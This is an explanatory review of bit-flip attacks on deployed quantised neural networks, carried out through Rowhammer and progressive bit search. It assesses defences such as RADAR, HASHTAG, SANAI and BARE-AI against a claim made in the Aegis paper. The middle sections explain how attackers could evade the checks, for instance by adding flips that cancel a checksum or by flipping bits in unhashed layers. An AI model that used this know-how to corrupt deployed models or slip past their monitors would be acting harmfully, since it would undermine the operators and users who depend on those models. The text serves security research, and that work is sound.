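# Why defences against untargeted bit-flip attacks on neural networks need trusted software or leave targeted attacks open

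## What is a bit-flip attack, and what makes one targeted?

A bit-flip attack changes a few of the bits (zeros and ones) that store the weights of a trained and deployed neural network in a computer's memory. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the network turns an input into an answer. A large network has millions of weights, but flipping a dozen or so well-chosen bits can be enough to ruin it.

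In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to push the network's accuracy down to the level of random guessing. A targeted attack is harder to notice because the attacker picks certain inputs and a wrong answer for them, and tries to leave the network's behaviour on all other inputs intact.

Most of the early defences dealt with untargeted attacks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) claimed in *Aegis* that these defences either need an extra piece of trusted software or make the network more vulnerable to targeted attacks. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how weights are stored in memory and how researchers measure the effort an attack takes.

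### How a weight sits in memory

Training usually produces weights as floating-point numbers of 32 bits, a format that works like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and some for the exponent. Before deployment, engineers often quantise the model: they replace each weight with a small integer, usually of 8 bits, which saves memory and energy. Rakin, He and Fan, in *Bit-Flip Attack*, a conference paper of 2019, used a simple scheme for this that their later work kept. All the weights in a layer share one step size. For integers of $N$ bits it is

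$$\Delta w = \frac{\max|W|}{2^{N-1}-1}$$

where $\max|W|$ is the largest weight in the layer by magnitude. With 8 bits the divisor is 127. Each weight then becomes the nearest whole number of steps, and only that whole number goes into the weight's 8 bits.

Computers write negative integers in a convention known as two's complement, in which the top bit counts as a large negative number and the other bits count as ordinary powers of two. For 8 bits, $b_7$ down to $b_0$:

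$$\frac{w}{\Delta w} = -2^{7}\,b_7 + \sum_{i=0}^{6} 2^{i}\,b_i$$

A weight of 3 steps is stored as 00000011. Flipping the lowest bit changes it to 2, which hardly matters. Flipping the top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3, or −125. If the largest weight in the layer is 0.5, a step is about 0.004, so flipping the top bit moves the weight from a negligible 0.012 to −0.49, close to the strongest negative weight in the layer.

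A flip can do much more damage to a floating-point weight. Flipping the top bit of the exponent can make the weight extremely large, and Rakin and colleagues found that one such flip, in a weight picked at random, was enough to make an image classifier useless. The integer format limits the damage because every weight stays between −128 and 127 steps. A single flip in a quantised model usually has no visible effect, so an attacker has to flip several carefully chosen bits.

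Rowhammer is a fault in DRAM, a computer's main memory, that can change a bit without anyone writing to it. When a program accesses one row of memory cells very often, cells in the neighbouring rows leak charge faster than they should, and some lose the bit they hold. A program with no permission to write to a model's weights may therefore be able to change them if it runs on the same machine. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) also covers faults caused by lasers and by disturbed voltages or clock signals, but these generally require physical access to the hardware, whereas attackers can exploit Rowhammer remotely.

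(Attackers can also flip bits in the program that runs the model. *ObfusBFA* (2025) treats this as a separate class of attack from the more common one on the weights.)

### Finding the bits that matter

ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has about 93 million weight bits when each weight is stored in 8 bits. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 of them at random, the network lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. There are too many combinations of flips to test them all, so their method, progressive bit search, finds damaging bits one at a time.

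The attacker begins with a small batch of ordinary inputs, 256 pictures in the ImageNet experiments, and records the intact model's outputs for them. Correct labels are unnecessary, because those outputs serve as the reference. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ then measures how far the altered model departs from the reference. In symbols, the attacker wants altered bits $\hat{B}$ that maximise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\hat{B}),t\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;B),t\big)$$

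where $B$ is the original set of bits, $x$ the batch, $f$ the network and $t$ the reference outputs. The number of positions in which $\hat{B}$ and $B$ differ has to stay within a limit $N_b$. Each round of the search goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every bit, which is an estimate of how strongly the loss responds to a change in that bit. In each layer, pick the bit with the largest gradient, whatever its sign.
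2. Flip the first layer's candidate, run the batch again, write down the loss and put the bit back. Do the same for every other layer.
3. Compare the layers and flip, this time for good, the candidate that raised the loss most.
4. Start again with the altered model, because every gradient has now changed.

A bit that is already 1 can only flip to 0, so a flip helps the attacker only if the gradient points in the direction the bit can move.

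In the storage formula, bit $i$ is worth $2^i$ steps, so the size of its gradient is the size of the whole weight's gradient times $2^i\Delta w$. Within any one weight, the top bit's gradient is 128 times as large as the lowest bit's, so top bits tend to rank highest. But a gradient is only reliable for tiny changes, and flipping the top bit changes the weight by 128 steps. That is a good reason for the second step, in which the attacker tries each candidate.

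Rakin and colleagues flipped 13 bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 and cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69.5% (69.8% before quantisation) to 0.1%, the same as blind guessing. Thirteen is the median of five runs with different batches. ResNet-50, which has more than twice as many bits, needed 11 flips. The number can vary widely with the batch. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, one network took between 8 and 31 flips.

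All this assumed that an attacker can flip any bit. In real memory, only some cells are weak enough to flip, and a given cell flips in only one direction at a time. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) restricted the search to bits that could be flipped in their test machine's memory, then carried out the attack on that machine. They broke all twelve combinations of network and dataset they tried, with between 2 and 24 flips. Four of those combinations also appear in the 2019 paper, so the results can be compared.

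| Network and dataset (8-bit weights) | Flips needed if any bit can flip (2019, median of five runs) | Flips needed if only weak memory cells can flip (2020, fewest found) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 13 | 24 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 11 | 23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 11 | 23 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21 |

The physical restriction can't explain most of the doubling for ResNet-20, because Yao and colleagues still needed 20 flips when they lifted it. The difference may instead come mostly from how each group trained its network or from details of the search.

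Flip counts are less exact than they look, partly because progressive bit search is greedy. It picks the most damaging bit it finds in each round and never checks whether another combination would need fewer flips. If it reaches its goal in 13 flips, a smaller set may still exist. When researchers use the same search to evaluate a defence, a higher count may mean that the model is harder to damage, or only that the defence has made the search less effective.

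### What the attacker knows, and how many bits are too many

Rakin and colleagues assume the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights, but not the training data or the details of training. Yao and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that many services run models anyone can download, and that attackers can sometimes recover private weights through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its power consumption. Their attacker runs a program without special privileges on the same machine as the victim's, and the operating system is uncompromised and up to date. The attacker flips bits only after the model is deployed, so inspecting it beforehand does not help.

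Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the defence, including its algorithm and parameters. Researchers call an attack redesigned with this knowledge an adaptive attack. Wang and colleagues do assume that the attacker cannot read or guess random numbers that the system draws while it runs, because their own defence depends on them. Overestimating the attacker is sensible when testing a defence, as *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* points out, because a defence that holds against someone who knows everything should hold against someone who knows less.

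Little has changed since then. *BARE-AI* (2026) still names progressive bit search among the attacker's tools, although its threat model covers 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point weights as well as 8-bit integers. However, *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the weights. If such attacks prove reliable, keeping a model's weights secret will offer less protection than one might hope.

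An attacker with unlimited flips could overwrite the victim's weights with any others that fit the same network. Hardening the model cannot prevent this, and Wang and colleagues say their goal is to make attacks harder. Researchers measure this difficulty in flips. For untargeted attacks, they usually report how many flips it takes to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing. For targeted attacks, they often fix a flip budget, the number of bits they assume an attacker can change, and report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that receive the attacker's chosen answer.

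In the DeepHammer paper by Yao and colleagues, the largest number of bit flips that any of the twelve combinations needed was 24, for ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues cite 24 as the maximum budget that DeepHammer allows, which reads too much into the source, because nothing in its results suggests that a 25th flip would have failed. Yao and colleagues flipped a chain of 20 bits in another network in 96 seconds.

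Wang and colleagues allowed 50 flips in their main experiments, to be generous to the attacker. They also ran tests with up to 500, which they call unrealistic, and used 10 when they reproduced a targeted attack on a physical machine. They estimate that 50 flips would take several hours, because a single flip took them tens or even hundreds of seconds. Yao and colleagues were far faster, making 20 flips in 96 seconds. This may be partly because they changed at most one bit in each 4-kilobyte page of memory, while the attack that Wang and colleagues reproduced needs to change several in the same page.

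Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the memory. Yao and colleagues simulated sturdier memory by discarding all but 0.1% of the weak cells they had found, and their attack then succeeded on only two of four networks. A budget of 50 is best treated as a convention about how much effort an attacker will put in, and it could be too high or too low for a particular machine.

### Three goals, and a second meaning of "targeted"

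Targeted attacks differ in which inputs the attacker wants to control.

The narrowest goal is to make the network assign a single sample, such as one particular picture, to a class the attacker chooses, without affecting its output for any other sample. Such a small change can take few bit flips. Wang and colleagues cite an attack of this type that needs fewer than eight on average against an 8-bit ResNet-18.

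A broader targeted attack makes the network mislabel a whole class. In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) flipped 27 bits to make ResNet-18 label every ImageNet picture of a hen as a goose. Accuracy on the other classes was 59.35% afterwards. The intact 8-bit network had scored 69.5% in the 2019 work, so an operator who monitored accuracy might well have noticed the attack.

The third goal is to give the network a backdoor. After the flips, the network gives the attacker's chosen answer for any input that contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker adds, and treats other inputs as usual. The attacker has to tamper with the input as well as the memory, but can control the answer for any picture that can carry the pattern.

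These goals share a double objective. A targeted attacker who wants to stay hidden has to lower two losses at once, one for the wrong answer on the chosen inputs and one for the right answers on all other inputs, whereas an untargeted attacker raises a single loss as far as possible.

Untargeted and targeted attacks can overlap. Yao and colleagues found that an untargeted attack made the network put nearly all inputs in one class, rather than scatter its answers at random. They could also choose that class by running the search on a batch of pictures from it. With 18 flips, they sent 99.63% of all test pictures to the chosen class. Rakin, He and colleagues count this kind of result as targeted, since the attacker chooses the answer. But it lacks the stealth that makes targeted attacks worrying, because the network is obviously useless afterwards.

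"Targeted" can describe either the bits or the outputs. In the full title of the DeepHammer paper, which includes the phrase "targeted chain of bit flips", it describes the bits: the attacker picks them deliberately instead of flipping them at random. Practically every serious attack on a quantised model is targeted in this sense, because random flips achieve so little. Yao and colleagues nevertheless state in their discussion that DeepHammer is mainly an untargeted attack, because it lowers overall accuracy without controlling the output class. The claim about defences uses "targeted" in this second sense, where the attacker chooses the outputs. A reader who misses the difference could mistake a defence against "targeted bit flips" for protection against backdoors, when its designers may have measured only overall accuracy.

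### The claim about defences

Jialai Wang, Ziyuan Zhang and their colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, presented Aegis, a defence against targeted bit-flip attacks (BFAs), at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. As part of their case for a new defence, they write in the abstract that earlier defences against untargeted attacks "either require extra trustworthy applications or make models more vulnerable to targeted BFAs".

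The two halves concern different families of defence. The first half is about integrity checking, in which a defender compares the weights in memory, or a summary of them, with a protected reference. Wang and colleagues accept that such checks can catch both targeted and untargeted attacks, but object that they generally need a trusted and secure process to monitor the model continuously, which uses resources and is unavailable on many devices. Readers can assess this half largely by examining the assumptions behind each defence.

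The second half of the claim is about model hardening, where a defender changes the model itself so that an attack needs more flips. This half rests on measurements. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues state without qualification that hardened models are more vulnerable to targeted attacks, but in discussing their results they write only that defences built for untargeted attacks "might make models even more vulnerable". They describe four hardening methods from earlier work and tested two of them, both of which use binarisation, which trains a model so that each weight takes one of only two values and fits in a single bit.

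## What do defences that check the weights have to trust?

The first half of Wang and colleagues' claim concerns integrity checking, where the defender leaves the network as it is and checks whether anyone has changed it. The check has four steps.

1. Before deployment, compute a summary of the intact weights, such as a sum or a hash (a short code that a function derives from a long string of data), and keep it as the reference.
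2. While the model runs, compute the same summary from the weights now in memory.
3. Compare the result with the reference.
4. If the two differ, respond: raise an alarm, load a clean copy of the weights or repair the damage.

A complete check of the weights catches flips that plant a backdoor as well as flips that ruin accuracy, because both change the weights. But an attacker who can change the weights may also be able to change the reference they are compared with so that it matches, or alter the program that makes the comparison. The defender therefore has to keep some part of the check out of the attacker's reach.

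The time between checks also matters. If the checker runs once an hour, an attacker can flip bits just after a check and have nearly an hour before the next one could detect the change.

### RADAR: a small checksum for every group of weights

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) built their check around the flips that progressive bit search chooses. They ran the search 100 times on each of two 8-bit networks, with ten flips per run. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 hit the top bit of a weight, as did 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18. Most of the chosen weights were close to zero, where a top-bit flip produces a very large wrong value.

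The weights sit in DRAM, where Rowhammer can reach them, and pass through the processor's on-chip memory just before use. RADAR checks them at that point, during inference, which leaves an attacker almost no time between the check and the calculation. For each layer, the defender divides the weights into groups of $G$ and adds up each group to get a sum $M$. Two bits, called a signature, then summarise the whole group:

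$$S_A=\left\lfloor \frac{M}{256}\right\rfloor \bmod 2,\qquad S_B=\left\lfloor \frac{M}{128}\right\rfloor \bmod 2$$

The brackets mean "round down", and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Flipping a weight's top bit changes the weight by exactly 128 steps, as when 3 became −125 in the earlier example. The sum also changes by 128, so $\lfloor M/128\rfloor$ changes by one and $S_B$ switches. Two top-bit flips in the same direction change the sum by 256, which switches $S_A$ but not $S_B$. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out, so neither $S_A$ nor $S_B$ changes.

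An attacker could exploit that last case by adding flips to balance the sum. Li and colleagues make this difficult with two secrets. A 16-bit key, different for each layer, determines which weights to add and which to subtract, so the attacker cannot tell whether two flips will cancel. The check also interleaves the weights, grouping ones that lie some distance apart in the layer, and the defender can keep that distance secret. When the researchers gave the attacker ten extra flips for balancing, the check caught about as many flips as before with interleaving, but missed many more without it.

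Against the ordinary attack on ResNet-18, RADAR detected about 96% of the flips. It then sets every weight in a suspicious group to zero, which removes the huge wrong value. This also destroys some good weights, but most are near zero anyway. Ten flips had cut the network's ImageNet accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%. Zeroing restored it to 66.33% with groups of 128 weights and to 60.69% with groups of 512. The paper's abstract gives the recovered accuracy as above 69%, but the best result in its tables for ten flips is 66.33%.

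The storage and time overheads are also lowest with groups of 512, the setting with the weaker recovery. The signatures then take up 5.6 kilobytes, and the check adds 1.83% to the inference time in a simulation (0.58% without interleaving). Groups of 128 would need four times as many signatures, or about 22 kilobytes.

Li and colleagues keep the signatures in on-chip memory (SRAM), which they assume the attacker cannot touch. They also assume that the attacker knows about the checksum but not the key or the interleaving, and cannot corrupt the kernel, the core of the operating system. They point out that an attacker who could corrupt the kernel could break the system anyway.

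### HASHTAG: a hash for the most sensitive layers

RADAR covers all the weights, but its signature detects changes to some bits better than others. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) uses a hash that responds to every bit, but applies it to only a few layers.

Their method, the Pearson hash, starts with a table $T$ that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in shuffled order. It takes in a layer's 8-bit weights one after another:

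$$h_n = T(h_{n-1}\oplus x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the next weight, $h_{n-1}$ is the hash so far, and $\oplus$ compares two bit strings and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The table never maps two different inputs to the same output, so if one weight changes, the hash changes at that point and stays different to the end. The check therefore always detects a single altered weight. If two or more weights change, a later change can undo the effect of an earlier one, which happens by chance once in 256 cases.

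To choose the layers, Javaheripi and Koushanfar estimate how much the loss would change if a weight $p$ reversed its sign. Their score is proportional to

$$\left(p\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p}\right)^2$$

They average the five highest scores in each layer, rank the layers by that average and hash the top ones. In tests that ran the ordinary progressive bit search 50 times on each of six networks, hashing very few layers was enough to catch every attack. AlexNet and VGG11 needed one layer, ResNet-18 and ResNet-20 needed two, and MobileNetV2 needed five of its 53. There were no false alarms, because unchanged weights always give the same hash. Each layer takes at most 257 bytes, one for the hash and 256 for the table.

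When the hashes differ, the user removes the model from memory and reloads the weights from their source. The defence therefore also depends on a clean copy that the attacker cannot reach. RADAR's cruder response does not need a clean copy.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar allow the attacker to know the hash function and which layers it covers, but the hash values and the order in which the weights enter the hash must stay secret. They assume that the hashes are stored in SRAM. They argue that secrets of under five kilobytes would be a hard target for Rowhammer even in ordinary memory, though an attack on the reference hashes would still be possible.

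The check depends heavily on keeping the order secret. After a first malicious flip, an attacker who knows the order and the table can follow the original and altered hashes through the layer and look for a weight at which they differ in only one bit. Flipping that bit of the weight makes the hashes equal again. Two bytes can differ in 255 ways, eight of which involve a single bit, so such a weight should appear roughly every 32 weights. Evading the check would then take about one extra flip, provided the memory cell can flip in the right direction. A random shuffle of the weights would be practically impossible to guess, but the paper's example only reorders the axes of the weight array, and an array with four axes has just 24 such orders.

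### Software hashes, second models and decoys

ModelShield, from 2021, also verifies hashes of the weights at run time, but as a software extension to ordinary deep-learning frameworks. It fits the phrase "extra trustworthy application" because the defender has to install the extension and trust both it and its stored hashes.

Liu, Wen and Wang proposed a check based on weight encoding in 2020. As Javaheripi and Koushanfar describe it, the defender uses gradients to find sensitive weights and trains a classifier to recognise when someone has altered them. In the figures they cite for ResNet-20, the check detected 96% of attacks but also raised an alarm on 12% of intact models. The check also depends on the classifier itself staying intact.

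DeepDyve, also from 2020, checks the answers instead of the weights. A second, smaller network classifies the same input, and if the two networks disagree, the main one runs again. According to Javaheripi and Koushanfar, the system then accepts the main network's second answer. This corrects a temporary fault, which is unlikely to occur twice. But a flipped bit in memory stays flipped until something overwrites it, so the second run will usually repeat the mistake. An attacker can also flip bits in the smaller network's weights.

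*BARE-AI* describes the method of NeuroPots (2023) as detection with "honeypot neurons", decoys meant to draw the attacker's flips to places the defender watches. Decoys save effort because the defender can concentrate on a small part of the network. But they work only if the attacker fails to recognise them or finds them too useful to avoid. A targeted attacker optimises a different loss from an untargeted one and might not be drawn to the same neurons.

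### Where a check can miss a targeted attack

A complete check of the weights can catch both targeted and untargeted attacks. But most of these designs check only part of the weights to save time or storage, and the choice of which part is based on studies of untargeted attacks.

RADAR can miss flips below the top bit. Flipping the second-highest bit moves the sum by 64, and $\lfloor M/128\rfloor$ changes only if the sum crosses a multiple of 128. If the sums are evenly spread, that happens half the time. For the third-highest bit the chance is a quarter, and for the lowest it is less than 1%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the check is weaker below the top bit, but point out that an attacker who avoids the top bit needs about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage to ResNet-20. They suggest adding a third signature bit, which catches changes of 64 steps but can still miss flips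 below the second-highest bit.

Li and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, and their estimate of how many extra flips an attacker would need is for those attacks. RADAR should detect a targeted flip in a top bit as readily as an untargeted one, because the sum changes by the same amount. Their experiments don't show how many extra flips a targeted attacker would need when using only lower bits.

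HASHTAG can miss targeted attacks because it hashes only some layers. Javaheripi and Koushanfar say the method applies to other kinds of attack because any change to the parameters alters the hash, but this is true only in the layers they hash. They choose those layers by ranking each layer's effect on the overall loss. In ResNet-20, layers 1 and 7 scored highest, and the untargeted attack also hit them most often. Targeted attacks can concentrate on other layers. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) ran T-BFA, the class-mislabelling attack from the first section, and found that 97% of its flips landed in the final layer, where the network turns its internal features into a class. If that layer isn't hashed, HASHTAG won't detect those flips.

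An untargeted attacker could also exploit this. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume the attacker knows which layers the defender checks, but they tested a standard search that isn't designed to avoid those layers. We therefore can't infer much from their 100% detection rate about an attacker who flips bits only in unprotected layers.

The obvious remedy is to hash every layer. For ResNet-18, this would take about 5.4 kilobytes at 257 bytes per layer, though the time would also rise with the amount of data. RADAR's experiments give a rough idea of what a more thorough check costs. Li and colleagues compared it with a cyclic redundancy check, a standard error-detecting code that catches any one or two flipped bits in a group, wherever they are. On the simulated processor, it added about 10% to ResNet-18's inference time and needed 36.4 kilobytes. That may be acceptable where safety matters, so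 the gaps in coverage look more like a choice about cost than a limit of integrity checking. (A cyclic redundancy check is not designed to resist deliberate forgery either, so the need for a secret would remain.)

### Error-correcting memory

Some memory already has built-in error correction. A common type adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, an overhead of 12.5%. The memory controller, the circuit that reads and writes DRAM, recalculates the check bits on every read. It can correct any single bit flip in the 72-bit word and detect any two.

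Error-correcting memory stops more than the literature on bit-flip attacks sometimes suggests. Yao and colleagues changed at most one bit in each 4-kilobyte page, so no word would have contained more than one flip, and such memory should have corrected each one. To get past the error-correcting code, an attacker has to place at least three flips in the same word, which requires several weak cells close together.

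Error-correcting codes in DRAM are not a reliable defence against a determined attacker. Li and colleagues note that Rowhammer can defeat them. The check bits are in the same kind of memory as the data, and the code's strength is public. If more bits flip than the code can handle, the memory may accept the corrupted word or "correct" it to another wrong value. Rahaman and colleagues tested their own hardware design, which used a somewhat stronger code. When the flips exceeded the code's capacity, the design silently made a wrong correction in 44% to 47% of blocks.

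A stronger code can tolerate more flips but needs more check bits for every word of a very large model. However, the defender only has to trust the memory controller, which the machine already relies on for everything else, rather than an additional program.

### SANAI: hiding the reference in the weights

Rahaman and colleagues propose SANAI, a defence that also uses an error-correcting code but needs no extra memory for the check bits. They first flip bits at random in one layer at a time to measure how much accuracy the network loses. They then compute check bits for the top few bits of each weight in the fragile layers, and store the check bits in the lowest bits of weights in sturdier layers, where small changes hardly affect accuracy.

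A secret key scrambles the check bits and determines which weights share a block. In the version Rahaman and colleagues use to protect image classifiers, a block covers the top four bits of 24 weights and can repair up to four flips. Without the key, an attacker can't aim several flips at the same block. In their example with 1,000 blocks, an attacker who knows the grouping can break a block with five flips, while one who doesn't would need around 400.

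Their experiments show how much the grouping matters. With 500 flips in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, grouping neighbouring weights together left 22 blocks overloaded, and accuracy fell to 10.1%. When the same flips were tested with the secret grouping, no block received more than three flips, and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

Unlike RADAR and HASHTAG, SANAI also has direct results for targeted attacks. T-BFA succeeded on 95.7% of the attacked inputs in an unprotected ResNet-18 and on 4.9% in the protected one. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SANAI reduced the average attack success rate over 132 pairs of classes from about 98% to about 8%. SANAI protected the final layer, where almost all the flips landed.

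The code does not help when the attacked layer is outside the protected set. In one test of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ten flips cut its score on a multiple-choice exam from 71% to 27%, close to chance. Protecting 10% or 20% of the weights made no difference because the attacked layer was not among them. When 30% were protected, the attacked layer was included and the score recovered completely. In a test of the image classifier ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with 10% of the weights protected, SANAI repaired every protected block after 500 flips, but accuracy stayed at 1.5%.

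SANAI hides the reference in the weights, so it doesn't need safe storage for the check bits, but it still needs a trusted component, a key the attacker can't read. In tests on language models, attackers who had the key could overload blocks again, and for most budgets they did more damage than attackers facing a public grouping of neighbouring weights.

Something also has to do the decoding. Rahaman and colleagues' small hardware checker reads the weights on their way to the processor, but it only raises a flag and leaves the repair to software. Their trust boundary contains the checker, the circuit that switches its clock on and off, and the seed for the secret bits. The repair depends on the software decoder, which is outside that hardware. SANAI therefore has to trust a key and a decoder instead of a stored reference, and the decoder is close to the extra trustworthy application that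 Wang and colleagues object to.

### BARE-AI: watching behaviour from inside the chip

*BARE-AI* describes a defence that monitors each layer's activations, the intermediate values that pass from one layer to the next, instead of checking the weights directly. Hardware counters inside an AI accelerator, a chip designed to run neural networks, record statistics about these activations, including how many are near zero and how widely they are spread. A small classifier on the chip compares the statistics with a profile of the clean model. If it detects an attack, the system finds the layers that deviate most and resets their extreme weights to each layer's clean average.

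The monitor's few kilobytes of data are on the processor chip, in SRAM and registers, which Rowhammer does not affect. Because the monitor is so small, it can also keep three copies of its classifier and take a majority vote, which would be impractical for the whole model.

The monitor's safety depends on the firmware that configures it when the machine starts. The paper states that an attacker who compromises this firmware reduces the protection to that of the underlying platform, and it excludes attackers who modify the chip. It attributes the monitor's safety to a difference in memory technology, "not an appeal to trust". That is true of the memory cells, but the paper describes the monitor as a whole more accurately when it calls it a "minimal trusted computing base".

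SRAM is also safe from only some attacks. *BARE-AI* itself notes that lasers and disturbed voltages could target weights in SRAM. Defences that keep a key or a reference on the chip are therefore well suited to stopping a remote attacker who uses Rowhammer, but less suited to stopping someone with physical access to the device.

Monitoring a network's behaviour also loses the main advantage of a complete check of the weights, which works whatever the attacker's goal. The monitor in *BARE-AI* caught 95% of attacks that cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80% to 22%. Detection fell to between 70% and 75% when the flips hit only the digits of floating-point weights, not the exponent or sign, because such flips change the network's behaviour less. A successful backdoor is designed to leave ordinary behaviour nearly intact, so the monitor may have little to detect until the trigger appears.

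The rate was still 93.8% or higher in tests with attacks designed to suppress the monitored signals. But all the reported accuracies come from a larger set of classifiers running in software. The classifier that would go on the chip is a much smaller network distilled from them, which the researchers used to measure the hardware overhead.

### Is the trusted part an application?

The table lists what an attacker must be unable to alter or, for a secret, read. All the defences also need the operating system and the program that runs the model to be intact.

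| Defence | What has to stay out of the attacker's reach | Does it need an extra trusted program? |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR, by Li and colleagues | Signatures in on-chip memory, key, interleaving pattern | No, the check is part of inference |
| HASHTAG, by Javaheripi and Koushanfar | Hashes, secret order of the weights, clean copy for reloading | A small hashing routine |
| Weight encoding | Trained detector and its stored data | Yes, the detector |
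| DeepDyve | Weights of the second network | Yes, a second model |
| ModelShield | Software extension and its hashes | Yes |
| NeuroPots | Decoys' reference data | A checker for the decoys |
| Error-correcting memory | Memory controller | No |
| SANAI, by Rahaman and colleagues | Key, decoder and, in the hardware version, the checker and its seed | Yes, for repair |
| *BARE-AI* | On-chip monitor, start-up firmware | No, but it needs trusted firmware and new hardware |

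All of these defences need a trustworthy component, because each fails if the attacker controls the wrong part of it. "Extra trustworthy applications" is too narrow a description of these components. It fits ModelShield and DeepDyve, and HASHTAG if a short routine counts as an application. It does not fit RADAR, which runs its check inside each layer's calculations, or error-correcting memory, which uses no software.

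The objection is weaker in that broader form, though. An attacker who can rewrite the program that runs the model doesn't need to touch the weights, so any defence of the weights already assumes that this program is sound. RADAR's check can rely on the same assumption. Beyond that, it needs a few kilobytes of safe memory and a secret. Aegis also depends on a secret, the random numbers it draws while running.

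Secrecy may be the harder requirement to meet. If side channels can reveal a model's private weights, as Yao and colleagues argue, a defender can't assume that a key in the same memory will stay private.

The reported costs lend little support to Wang and colleagues' complaint about resources, at least for checks as light as RADAR and HASHTAG. Javaheripi and Koushanfar measured overheads of 0.03% of inference time or less on an embedded processor. (They compare this with up to 5.27% for RADAR, but RADAR checks every layer, while HASHTAG checked seven or eight in that comparison.)

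A better argument is that many devices lack a trusted monitor. A company designing its own embedded chip can set aside some on-chip memory for signatures and a key. Someone renting a server usually can't, because the processor manages its own caches and gives programs little control over what stays in them. The hardware monitor in *BARE-AI* and the hardware version of SANAI would both require a new chip, so neither can protect machines already in use.

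## How do defences that change the model make untargeted attacks expensive?

Progressive bit search does most of its damage by flipping the top bit of a weight close to zero. Model hardening changes the network's weights, training or structure to make each such flip less harmful.

A hardened model doesn't need the keys, references and checkers described in the previous section, because its weights don't have to be monitored while it runs. Its drawbacks are mostly retraining and lower accuracy.

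### The jump from small to large

Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by 128 steps and reverses its sign, so a weight of size $|w|$ ends up with size $128-|w|$. Small weights become much larger, but a weight of 64 keeps its size and becomes −64, and a weight of 100 shrinks to −28.

*Bit-Flips Attack and Defense*, by the GitHub user elliothe, reproduces logs of real flips that come with the attack's public code. In ResNet-18, the first flip turned a weight of 21 into −107 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by two points. The second turned −1 into 127 and lowered accuracy by almost eight more. In MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, a single flip from −41 to 87 cut accuracy from 71.1% to 0.2%. So the chosen weight isn't always close to zero, but its magnitude tends to increase.

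A top-bit flip does so much damage because it changes a weight by 128 steps, roughly the size of the layer's largest weight. Most weights are far smaller, because in most trained layers they form a bell curve around zero with a few large ones in the tails. If a typical weight is 20 steps, the flip changes it by more than six times its own size. A defender can reduce that ratio during training, or accept the change and limit how far its effects spread.

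### Piecewise clustering

He, Rakin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, proposed two remedies that reduce the ratio. The milder one, piecewise clustering, keeps the 8-bit weights but adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\Big(\big\|\theta_l^{+}-\mathbb{E}(\theta_l^{+})\big\|_2+\big\|\theta_l^{-}-\mathbb{E}(\theta_l^{-})\big\|_2\Big)$$

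Here $\theta_l^{+}$ is the set of positive weights in layer $l$, $\theta_l^{-}$ is the set of negative ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of each set. The penalty grows as weights move away from the average of their own set, so training pulls them into two clusters, one on each side of zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty (elliothe's instructions use 0.001).

Suppose the clusters sit at about 64 and −64 steps. Flipping a weight's top bit then moves it from one cluster to the other, which changes it by twice its size instead of six times. Few weights remain near zero, where an attacker could greatly enlarge them. But the penalty discourages small weights and outliers without eliminating them, so an attacker can look for any that remain.

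The loss of accuracy is modest. In *ZeBRA*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\lambda$. At 0.001, the 8-bit network had an accuracy of 91.06%, down from 92.41% without the penalty. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) reports a similar fall on the same dataset, from 92.16% to 91.01%. With 4-bit weights, the penalty raised accuracy in *ZeBRA* from 87.59% to 89.33%, possibly because two tight clusters fit more easily onto a grid of only 16 values.

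Park and colleagues also built a stronger untargeted attack and tried it on clustered models. Their attack, ZeBRA, makes its own pictures instead of needing a batch of real ones. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the values that passed through layer $i$ in training. The attacker starts from random noise, assigns it a random class and adjusts the pixels to reduce

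$$0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}+0.1\sum_i\Big(\|\tilde\mu_i-\mu_i\|_2^2+\|\tilde\sigma_i-\sigma_i\|_2^2\Big)$$

The first term is small when the network puts the picture in its assigned class. The second is small when the artificial pictures produce statistics $\tilde\mu_i$ and $\tilde\sigma_i$ close to the stored ones. The results look nothing like photographs, but they excite the network in much the same way. (Unadjusted noise did not work at all.)

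The attacker then runs the usual search on 64 of these pictures. If the search fails, the attacker makes a new batch and tries again. The attacker does all this before touching the victim's memory, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

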